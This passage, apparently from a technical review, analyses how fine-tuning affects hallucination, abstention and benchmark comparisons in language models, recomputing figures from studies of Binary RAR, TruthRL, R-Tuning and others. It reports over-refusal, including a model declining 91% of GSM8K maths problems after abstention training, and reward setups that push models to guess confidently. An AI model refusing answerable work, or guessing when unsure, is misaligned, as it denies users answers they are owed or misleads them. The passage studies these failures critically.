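| POPE (is an object present?) | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| RePOPE (POPE with corrected labels) | 93.8 | 93.4 |
| HallusionBench (visual illusions and misleading questions) | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| DASH (is an object present? Difficult images) | 79.0 | 76.3 |

RLAIF-V greatly improved the model's written answers but made it slightly worse at some tests of recognising what was in an image. Reporting only the first two tests would make the method look much better than reporting only the last four. Most of the losses are small enough that chance might explain them.

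The average score on six general benchmarks fell from 46.3 to 45.7 because the score on NaturalBench, which tests how well a model understands combinations of visual details, fell from 26.9 to 19.4. The average of the other five rose by 0.8 points.

Xiao and colleagues used DPO to train four other models on questions that contained small factual mistakes, such as a question about a car's chrome bumper when the bumper is yellow, and on matching questions without mistakes. Training improved scores on most of the hallucination tests and raised all four models' average scores on general tests by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

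SFT on the same questions and correct answers lowered InternVL-3.5-8B's accuracy on questions about several objects from 74.2% to 37.5%, and its score on MMStar, a general benchmark, from 68.0 to 63.3. DPO instead raised these scores to 76.5% and 68.3. Unlike SFT, DPO also used the rejected answers and compared the model with its original version during training.

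## Training a model to say "I don't know"

A model can hallucinate less without learning anything new by declining to answer questions it would have got wrong. The main drawback is that it also declines some questions it would have answered correctly.

### What Binary RAR withheld

Training with binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, made Qwen3-8B abstain much more often. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the model on PopQA and GPQA, telling it to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. We can work out from their figures how many correct answers the model gave up.

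On PopQA, the trained model declined 55.2% of the questions and got 40.2% of the rest right, so it answered 0.448 × 0.402, or about 18.0%, of all questions correctly. The original model got 71.2% of all questions wrong and 22.3% of its attempts right, so it must have attempted 71.2 / 0.777, or 91.6%, of the questions and answered about 20.4% of all questions correctly. The same calculation works for GPQA.

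| Share of all questions (%) | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Declined | 8.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 27.5 |
| Correct when forced to answer | 20.2 | 20.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

The trained model avoided about 18 wrong answers on PopQA for each correct answer it lost, but only about five on GPQA. It is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.05 of the credit for a right one on PopQA, or about 0.21 on GPQA.

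The trained model declined questions selectively. If the original model had randomly dropped questions until it attempted only 44.8% of PopQA, its correct answers would have fallen to about 10.0%, whereas the trained model got 18.0% correct. On GPQA, random abstention would have left 35.8% correct, compared with the trained model's 44.2%.

When Chen, Asai and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the model was slightly more accurate after training than before on both tests. It therefore seems to have kept its knowledge and become more cautious about using it. If we assume that the trained model gives the same answers to the questions it would attempt anyway, we can also estimate how often the withheld answers would be right. Forcing it to answer the rest of PopQA adds only 2.6 points, which means it gets about 5% of those questions right. On GPQA, it gets about 17% of them right, which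 is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Average forced-answer accuracy can stay the same when a model loses some facts, as long as it gains others. On GPQA, it may also overstate what the model can recall, because the model can recognise an answer among the options. Nor does forced-answer accuracy measure what users receive, since a user who is told "I don't know" doesn't get the answer that the model could have given if forced to answer.

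The smaller Qwen3-4B did slightly worse on this test. Its forced accuracy stayed at 16.4% on PopQA but fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA. Its wrong answers fell from 82.2% to 46.6% on PopQA and from 55.1% to 37.3% on GPQA.

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, but these models still answer questions because of the KL penalty. In the ideal solution described earlier, training removes the failing answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the passing ones. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 38% of the time, and declines 2% of the time. Without the wrong answers, it would be correct 97% of the time and decline 3% of the time. If it originally answers another question correctly only 1% of the time and declines 2% of the time, it would decline that question two times out of three after training. So the model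 learns to abstain mainly on questions it already rarely answered correctly.

### When an answer is worth giving

Withholding correct answers can be the right policy. As shown earlier, if a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's probability *q* of being right is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%, so a model should decline questions on which it is 60% confident, even though it would get most of them right.

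Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and an error scores −*c*, then adding *c* to every score and dividing by 1 + *c* changes the scores to 1, *c*/(1 + *c*) and 0. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to giving "I don't know" 75% of the credit for a correct answer.

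Developers can build such a threshold into the training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It trained the model with GRPO, so an abstention becomes more likely only if it scores above the average of the responses sampled for the same question, which happens when more of them are wrong than right. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, which approximates the 50% rule.

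### Error against coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a model attempts. To see how the error rate depends on coverage, an experimenter can rank a model's answers by confidence and measure the share that are wrong in the most confident 10%, then in the most confident 20%, and so on up to 100%. Plotted against coverage, these error rates form a curve, which rises if the model's confidence is informative, because the later answers are less reliable. At 100% coverage, the curve shows the error rate when the model must answer everything.

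A model that has only become more cautious moves to lower coverage on the same curve. A better-informed model makes fewer errors even at full coverage. Fine-tuning can also improve a model's judgement of which answers to trust, which lowers the error rate at partial coverage but doesn't change it at full coverage.

Varying the penalty for wrong answers also separates caution from knowledge. When there is no penalty and the instructions ask for a best guess every time, only knowledge affects the score. If a fine-tuned model beats the original only when errors are heavily penalized, it may just be more cautious, but if it also scores higher with no penalty, it must have more knowledge.

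By this test, Binary RAR did not noticeably increase Qwen3-8B's knowledge, since its error rate on PopQA when it answered every question was 79.8% before training and 79.4% after. Training may have made the model better at choosing which questions to answer. The trained model had an error rate of 59.8% when it answered 44.8% of the questions. An experimenter could take the original model's most confident answers to the same share of questions and check whether more than 59.8% of them are wrong.

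Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several different rewards for abstaining to get results at different coverages. They tested the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. When the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if *q* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. The second column lists these thresholds.

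| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 92.3% | 48.8% | 43.5% | 47.1% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 99.8% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 84.6% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 31.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 76.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 25.5% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 66.3% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 23.8% |

All four trained models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the original, so they did not just become more cautious. The model with a reward of −1 answered almost everything and got 60.3% right. The original would have reached only 56.5% even if it had correctly answered every question it declined. Since each question came with documents, the models may have become better at reading them without storing more facts.

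Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 20.1 points and correct answers by 3.7 points. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. About 63% of the answers lost in this second step were correct, which fits the theory that the model should now also decline questions on which it is between 50% and 75% confident. The extra caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Each row comes from a separate training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

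### Models that refuse too much

R-Tuning, an older method, uses SFT to teach abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues recreated it by asking the original model each training question 256 times. If the model never answered correctly, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They compared their version of R-Tuning with other training methods on four sets of factual questions, including CRAG, without supplying any documents. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B.

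| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 62.7% |
| TruthRL, abstention scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| TruthRL, abstention scored as 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 39.8% |

R-Tuning reduced wrong answers by 19.6 points, but it also reduced correct answers by more than a third. When the model did answer, it was no more likely to be right than the original model, so declining questions at random would have produced much the same result. Some of the drop in correct answers may come from SFT itself, which lowered accuracy even without the "I don't know" labels.

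The model trained using TruthRL with a neutral reward for abstaining declined to answer a similar share of questions but kept almost all of the original model's correct answers. Whether abstaining on nearly half of the questions is excessive therefore depends on how many of those questions the model would have answered correctly.

Qwen2.5-7B gave slightly fewer wrong answers when trained with R-Tuning than with TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many correct ones (9.8% against 18.6%). R-Tuning would look better if only hallucination rates were compared.

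The refusals can also spread to tasks outside the training data. After R-Tuning on factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The ordinary fine-tune suggests a cause other than over-refusal, although the result looks like an extreme case of it.

| Training on factual questions | GSM8K correct | GSM8K wrong | GSM8K declined |
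|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary SFT | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy by 66.7 points, even though it never taught the model to decline. Both SFT and R-Tuning trained the model on reference answers, which probably discouraged it from working through problems step by step. A version trained on the model's own reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", lost only 3.5 points. Most of R-Tuning's loss in mathematics may therefore come from the format of the training answers. The "I don't know" labels then turned most of the resulting errors into refusals.

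TruthRL's results show that the effects of abstention training do not have to spread in this way. But milder cases still occur. For example, the Recall Rewrite model refused some creative-writing requests.

### Rewards that discourage abstention

Training can also make a model too willing to answer. When TruthRL scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, only answering could earn a reward, and the model almost completely stopped abstaining.

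Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same problem in mathematics. They trained four models with reinforcement learning on competition questions, rewarding correct final answers, and then gave them questions with no determinate answer. In one, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive positive integers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original question stated that the list started at 1. The altered version omitted this, so the erased number could have several values. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

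This training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of human-written unanswerable problems from 30% to 8%. To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares training with and without these problems. Its last row is the average accuracy on five sets of solvable math problems, calculated from the published scores.

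| Without → with unanswerable training problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused unanswerable mathematics problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Refused unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Solved solvable mathematics problems | 52.8% → 50.0% | 53.4% → 49.8% | 49.4% → 47.2% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

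Refusals rose sharply in three of the four models, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by two to four points in all four. Shi and colleagues call this loss minimal. The loss was larger when half of the training problems were unanswerable. Average accuracy then fell from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% in Llama. Flawed training data may explain part of the loss. In a sample that Shi and colleagues checked by hand, about 13% of the altered problems were not valid unanswerable problems, so training may have rewarded refusals on some problems the model could have solved.

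The high refusal rates on factual questions are hard to interpret because all of those questions were unanswerable. A model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100%. Measuring over-refusal would also have required answerable factual questions.

The reward also gives the model little incentive to decline a valid problem that is too hard for it. Suppose the model estimates a 5% chance that a problem is unanswerable, and a 10% chance that its solution is right if the problem is answerable. Answering has an expected reward of 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, while declining has an expected reward of 0.05. The model does better by answering, even though it has about a 90% chance of being wrong. This training teaches a model to spot defective questions, which is a different skill from recognising which valid questions it is likely to get wrong.

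Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks create a similar incentive across the industry, since most score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Developers choose their data, methods and final models partly by benchmark scores, so they may unintentionally select models that guess.

On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA.

| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
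|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. The table does not show whether gpt-5-thinking-mini was less accurate because it could answer fewer questions or because it declined some it could have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues (2026) report that it was the more accurate of the two when the prompt stated the scoring rule, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test seems to have come from declining to answer.

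They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in four leading models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. In the ordinary test, this reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested, although at a penalty of zero the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

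Without the consistency check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid negative scores.

The argument about benchmarks relies on how developers respond to scores, which these experiments did not test. The evidence for the effect of training rewards is more direct. In experiments by Wei, Yang and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, abstention fell sharply when training scored it the same as a wrong answer.

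### Abstention in current models

The best models' scores on AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, have risen greatly since its launch. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025), which created the benchmark, attributed the strong results of Anthropic's models to low hallucination rates, and those of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to higher accuracy.

By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between these figures implies that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, which the benchmark defines as the share of those questions answered wrongly, was about 57%.

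Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. A low rate by this definition does not require much knowledge. A model that got nothing right, answered 8% of the questions wrongly and declined the rest would also have a rate of 8%, with a net score of −8.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because released models also differ in size, pretraining data and how long they reason before answering. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64, 65 or 67 depending on its reasoning setting, with no change in training. Version 1.1 also dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so its results are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

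### Refusing harmful requests

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that making chat models more factually accurate often made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. They traced this to components inside the model that carry information about both hallucination and refusal, so a change aimed at one can affect the other. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals for the same reason, even when developers have selected the data for safety.

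Their remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They use it to separate the features related to refusal from those related to hallucination, then steer the fine-tuning updates away from the directions associated with refusal. In their tests on commonsense reasoning and harmful requests, this preserved both refusals and performance on ordinary tasks.

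General performance benchmarks can miss this cost completely. Chen, Asai and colleagues looked for side effects of Binary RAR using ten benchmarks that cover chat, instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and code, but none of these benchmarks tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

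## Choosing a matched baseline

Whether fine-tuning seems to help or harm a model can depend on which other model we compare it with. A matched baseline differs from the fine-tuned model only in the component being tested. The experiments with NoiseFiT, PRISM and Binary RAR each fall short of this in some way, but all three papers publish enough figures for a reader to correct part of the comparison.

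### Two baselines for two questions

A developer deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model needs to know how it differs from the original model, which is the total effect of the training. A researcher who has added something to the training, such as noise, also needs to know what the addition did, and for that the right comparison is a plain fine-tune. The two effects are linked by a simple sum:

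total effect = effect of plain fine-tuning + effect of the added component

On NoiseFiT's hallucination test, where higher is better, plain fine-tuning lowered Gemma-3-1B's score by 3.0 points. The best noisy fine-tuning run scored 7.0 points above plain fine-tuning, and so 4.0 points above the original model.

The table shows the same calculation for all five models that Khadangi and colleagues trained. The last column uses the average of all the noisy runs that have a hallucination score instead of the best noisy run.

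| Model | Original → plain → best noisy run | Total effect | Plain fine-tuning | Added component | Average noisy run minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.4 → 28.8 → 36.6 | +10.2 | +2.4 | +7.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6 → 54.0 → 55.8 | +7.2 | +5.4 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50.6 → 47.6 → 54.6 | +4.0 | −3.0 | +7.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 → 66.4 → 70.2 | +10.2 | +6.4 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
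| Mistral-7B | 70.6 → 77.2 → 78.4 | +7.8 | +6.6 | +1.2 | −1.0 |

In three of the five models, plain fine-tuning produced most of the total gain, so comparing only with the original would have greatly overstated the effect of noise. The last column shows a different problem. Each model had at least four noisy runs but only one plain run, and the best of several runs will usually beat a single run even if noise has no effect. The noisy Gemma runs averaged about 50.7, almost exactly the original's score.

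A baseline can also be an earlier point in the same training run. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on general instructions left a small Qwen model's accuracy on held-out facts 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where the run started. The 7.4-point drop is useful for judging how much accuracy early stopping could have preserved, but it is a poor measure of total harm because the peak is the highest of many measurements, and later scores would tend to fall below it by chance alone.

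### What has to be equal

A plain fine-tune is a matched baseline only if the rest of the experiment stays the same.

| Hold equal | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Starting model | An instruction-tuned model has more instruction following to lose than a base model |
| Training data | Filtering out doubtful facts also changes the number, length and subjects of the examples |
| Training steps | A run that stops earlier may have forgotten less simply because it learned less |
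| Other loss terms | A KL penalty added alongside the new component may be what protected the general scores |
| Tuning effort | The best of ten runs competes with a single run at default settings |
| Prompt format | A model may know an answer but give it in a form that the grader rejects |
| Decoding | Random sampling can produce more errors than always choosing the most probable token |
| Judge | A different judge, or one related to the source of the training data, may score the same answers differently |

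Decoding can account for an entire published gain. The clearest evidence comes from contrastive decoding, a method for models that describe images. At each step, the model runs once on the real input and once on a corrupted one, and the method favours tokens that score higher on the real input than on the corrupted one. It also applies a filter that usually rules out any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the contrast and the filter separately in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object missing from the image.

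| How the model chooses tokens | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding, with the filter | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| The filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Always the most probable token | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Contrastive decoding looks mildly useful in one model when compared with ordinary sampling. Always choosing the most probable token does better in all three models, and so does using the filter without the contrast. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive adjustment in LLaVA with random numbers of a similar size, the rate fell from 57.2 to 51.4. An earlier study, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), matched the method's gains on an object recognition test with sham adjustments unrelated to hallucination.

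These experiments involve no fine-tuning, but the same difference in decoding could distort a fine-tuning comparison. If a researcher sampled randomly from the original LLaVA but always took the most probable token from a fine-tuned copy, the copy could appear to hallucinate 7.4 points less even if fine-tuning had no effect.

### When better tuning erases the gain

Using identical settings for two methods can favour one of them. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) looked at 64 studies of low-rank adapters and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. It then compared plain LoRA with nine proposed improvements, tuning each method's settings separately. With tuned learning rates, all ten methods peaked within 1–2% of each other. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the gap between the best and worst methods was 0.84 points, averaged over three runs.

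The best learning rates were far apart, however. PiSSA, one of the nine variants, needed a rate about ten times lower than plain LoRA's. Classical theory offers an explanation, since the best rate is roughly proportional to

1 / (largest curvature of the loss)

PiSSA starts training at a point where the loss curves much more steeply than it does at plain LoRA's starting point. A large step overshoots when the curvature is steep, so any single learning rate will suit one method better than the other. Equal tuning effort therefore means giving each method a comparable search over a range wide enough to include its best learning rate.

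Lee, Ko and colleagues measured only how well the models learned the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, also measured how much of their existing ability the models lost. They compared ordinary SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a model trains on its own answers and the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is given the reference answer. Earlier work had presented SDFT as a way to avoid the severe forgetting that SFT causes.

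Much of that forgetting came from the training settings. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to use software tools, the SFT run with the highest score on the new task forgot a great deal. Another SFT run, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on general benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues also retested the case in which *Retaining by Doing* had found the most forgetting from SFT. With different settings, SFT learned the new task as well as reinforcement learning did and caused almost no forgetting. Some of reinforcement learning's reported advantage over SFT may therefore be due to badly tuned SFT.

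A fair baseline requires a search for good training settings, and a lower learning rate may not be better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B-Base after one epoch of training on reasoning examples at two learning rates, one five times the other. The model's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower rate. Its score on HaluEval, a hallucination test, was also worse at the lower rate (59.8% against 76.0%). If a researcher chose the lower rate because it seemed gentler, almost any new method would look good against that baseline.

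A full search takes a lot of compute, but Joshi and colleagues found two shortcuts. Choosing settings by three general benchmarks (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests) led to the same choices as using all nine kinds of test. For SFT, a guided search that tried four settings instead of all 21 found the best run on two tasks. On the third, it found a run whose combined score for gains and losses was within 2.7 points of the best.

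### Auditing NoiseFiT

Khadangi and colleagues used the same data and adapters for every run, generated all the test answers with the same decoding settings, and published hallucination scores for the original model, the plain fine-tune and the noisy runs in each of 17 categories. This makes it possible to separate the total effect from the component's effect, as above.

The plain fine-tune does not isolate the effect of the noise, because it also lacks the soft loss and the consistency loss. One control would keep NoiseFiT's whole loss and set the noise to zero. The consistency loss would then vanish, but the soft loss would vanish only at a temperature of 1. At any other temperature, the soft loss would still pull the model towards a flatter or sharper version of its own predictions, which might affect hallucination without any noise. Another control would add the noise but train only on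 the ordinary loss, as NEFTune does. Comparing these two runs with the existing ones could show whether the benefit comes from the noise, the extra loss terms or the combination.

The table of general benchmarks omits the original models, so we don't know how well Gemma followed instructions before either kind of training. The paper concludes that NoiseFiT improves reliability "without sacrificing capability". That claim is about the total effect, but the paper's benchmarks measure only the effect of the added component.

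The improvements cited in the text also come from different runs. Gemma's best hallucination score comes from the run with a base noise level of 0.1, while its IFEval gain comes from a run at 0.01. Nobody can deploy both models at once, so a claim about a trade-off needs both scores from the same model.

Grok 3 both wrote the training data and judged the test. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favour models trained on data from the same model or a related one. The plain and noisy models both learned from Grok's answers, so most of this bias should cancel when we compare them. The original models did not, so the bias could inflate the total effect, which is measured against them. This makes Gemma's 4.0-point total gain more exposed to the bias than the 7.0-point gain between the plain and noisy models. Checking short answers about capitals and currencies leaves less room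 for favouritism than rating style does. A second judge could easily test for any that remains.

Prompt format raises a similar doubt. Every test question was enclosed in special markers that open and close a chat turn. Four of the five original models had no instruction tuning, so plain fine-tuning may have partly taught them how to reply in this format.

### Auditing PRISM

Xu and colleagues compared PRISM on three models with two rival methods and a plain fine-tune on the same data. They kept decoding the same where they could, even dropping the search procedure that one rival normally uses. They also tested the parts of their method separately, which lets readers check their sweep of the penalty weight *λ*.

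In that sweep, the scores at *λ* = 0 are identical to the plain fine-tune's, and those at *λ* = 0.1 are identical to the full method's. According to the test of components, the full method also uses "knowledge masking", which seems to mean leaving doubtful facts out of the ordinary loss. The first step of the sweep therefore appears to change both *λ* and the masking. The paper's description of the masking is not entirely consistent, though, because its main formula applies the ordinary loss to every token.

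| Qwen3-4B | Factual average | General average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tune (the sweep's *λ* = 0) | 74.01 | 75.35 | 60.81 |
| Masking without the penalty | 73.84 | 74.99 | 61.74 |
| Penalty without masking | 74.33 | 72.97 | 52.31 |
| Masking and penalty (*λ* = 0.1) | 74.49 | 77.06 | 63.40 |

The second row is the better baseline for the penalty. The penalty adds 0.65 points to the factual average and 2.07 to the general average over that baseline, compared with 0.48 and 1.71 over the plain fine-tune. Using the plain fine-tune as the baseline therefore slightly understated the penalty's benefit. But without masking, the same penalty lowered the general average by 2.4 points, mostly because IFEval scores fell. Either the penalty needs masking to avoid this drop, or IFEval scores vary a lot between runs.

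The results for Qwen3-8B point towards the second explanation. Its plain fine-tune scored 45.66 on IFEval, while the two rivals both scored 61.00 and PRISM scored 61.92. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 60.81 after the same plain training. Three different methods are unlikely to have repaired the same weakness by about the same amount, so the plain run was probably an unlucky one. Its low IFEval score accounts for all of PRISM's general gain on this model, since the general average rises by 3.9 points with IFEval and falls by 0.2 without it. If the plain fine-tune had scored 61 like the rivals, the gain would have been about 0.1. Xu and colleagues point out that IFEval drives the improvement, and they advise against reading it as better reasoning or coding. Repeating the plain run would show how much of the gain is real.

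On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rises from 47.31 to 47.97 even though MMLU falls from 50.70 to 47.72 and IFEval from 45.84 to 43.07. The average rises mainly because HumanEval gains 7.0 points, or about eleven of its 164 programming problems. MMLU has thousands of questions but gets the same weight. Someone who wants a knowledgeable model would gain 1.4 points on the factual average but lose three points on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

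All the models in the main comparison are fine-tuned, so it shows what PRISM adds to SFT but gives no total effect.

### Auditing Binary RAR

Chen, Asai and colleagues reported the original model's results on every benchmark, so the total effect is easy to see. They also varied the reward and the KL penalty, tested the model with and without the option to abstain, and used different judges for the final tests than for the training rewards.

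Their rule was to stop training if any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%. They then used the same ten benchmarks as evidence that general performance had survived, so they tested the model on scores that had helped them select it. This probably made little difference to the main result, because the largest relative fall in the Qwen3-8B run was about 4%, on ArenaHard, well inside the limit. Testing on benchmarks that played no part in the stopping decision would remove the doubt.

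The rule matters more for the comparison with VeriScore, the reward for the share of supported claims. That run's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so either the rule did not apply to it or the reported checkpoint came after the run passed the limit. A fairer comparison would use the last checkpoint of each run that was still within the 10% limit. The VeriScore model would then have scored at least 49.2 on AlpacaEval instead of 42.2, but it might also have made more false claims than the reported version. The two runs also differed in how they retrieved evidence and how many steps they trained for.

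Reinforcement learning needs some reward, so there is no plain fine-tune to use as a baseline. The closest match is the run that used the same algorithm with a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward. Compared with the original Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR reduced the share of false or unsupported claims in long answers by 24.4 points and raised the general average by 0.6 points. Compared with the quality-reward run, its share of such claims was 27.9 points lower and its general average 1.6 points higher. The second comparison only roughly measures what the factual reward adds, because the quality reward has side effects of its own.

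In the paper's abstract, the 39.3% for long answers is a relative reduction, but the 44.4% for PopQA and the 21.7% for GPQA are differences in percentage points.

| Test | Before → after | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (claims) | 61.9% → 37.5% | **24.4** | **39%** |
| PopQA (questions) | 71.2% → 26.8% | 44.4 | 62% |
| GPQA (questions) | 50.0% → 28.3% | 21.7 | 43% |

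The reduction on GPQA was slightly larger in relative terms than the one in long answers, but the abstract makes it look about half as large because it mixes absolute and relative figures. This understates the method's effect here, but in another paper the same mixture could overstate it.

### A control that isolates the cause

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* includes a good example of a matched baseline, a run trained only on known facts. It used the same starting model, question format and test as the run with new facts. Its held-out accuracy stayed high, so the experimenters could conclude that fine-tuning in this format was harmless by itself.

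The match is imperfect because removing half of the examples also halves the number of updates in each pass through the data. The comparison of realistic place names with random identifiers avoids this problem because both versions had the same number of new facts and the same training procedure. The model also learned all the facts in both versions, so the difference in forgetting cannot be due to one version having learned less.

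### Comparing at an operating point

Even with a matched baseline, comparing one run of each method can mislead if one method changes the model more than the other. A method that barely changes the model will usually preserve its general scores. To find out which method does less damage, we need to compare them at settings that give the same benefit, such as the same hallucination rate.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model using two methods, A and B, at three strengths each. The original model has a hallucination rate of 50% and a general score of 70.

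| Strength | A: hallucination rate | A: general score | B: hallucination rate | B: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40% | 70 | 45% | 69.5 |
| Medium | 30% | 69 | 35% | 68 |
| Strong | 20% | 61 | 25% | 62 |

In the full table, A has both a lower hallucination rate and a higher general score than B at mild and medium strength. But a paper that compares B at medium strength with A at full strength will report that B preserves general performance much better, by 68 to 61.

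B's strong version is harder to judge. No single version of A is at least as good on both measures, so B's strong version is on the trade-off frontier. But if both scores are averages over questions, sending half of all questions to A's medium version and half to its strong version would give a hallucination rate of 25% and a general score of 65, three points above B. Other splits would give the other points on the straight line between those two versions on a plot. A single model trained at an intermediate strength might land above or below that line, so researchers should train one rather than assume its score.

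The result of a real comparison can also depend on the operating point. Joshi and colleagues capped the drop in average general score, then found the largest gain on the new task that each method could achieve within that cap.

| New task | Limit of 2 points: SFT | Limit of 2 points: SDFT | Limit of 3 points: SFT | Limit of 3 points: SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | +34.6 | +31.2 | +35.6 | +36.0 |
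| Tool use | +25.1 | +27.1 | +28.5 | +28.5 |
| US bar exam questions | +7.3 | +8.6 | +7.3 | +18.5 |

Tuning SFT properly removed most of SDFT's claimed advantage on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, the two methods were close at a limit of two points, but SDFT gained more than twice as much at three points, so better tuning of the baseline does not erase every gain. SDFT had twice as many candidate runs as SFT, which gave it a small advantage in the search. The researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and reported scores on another, except for tool use, which had only 97 test examples.

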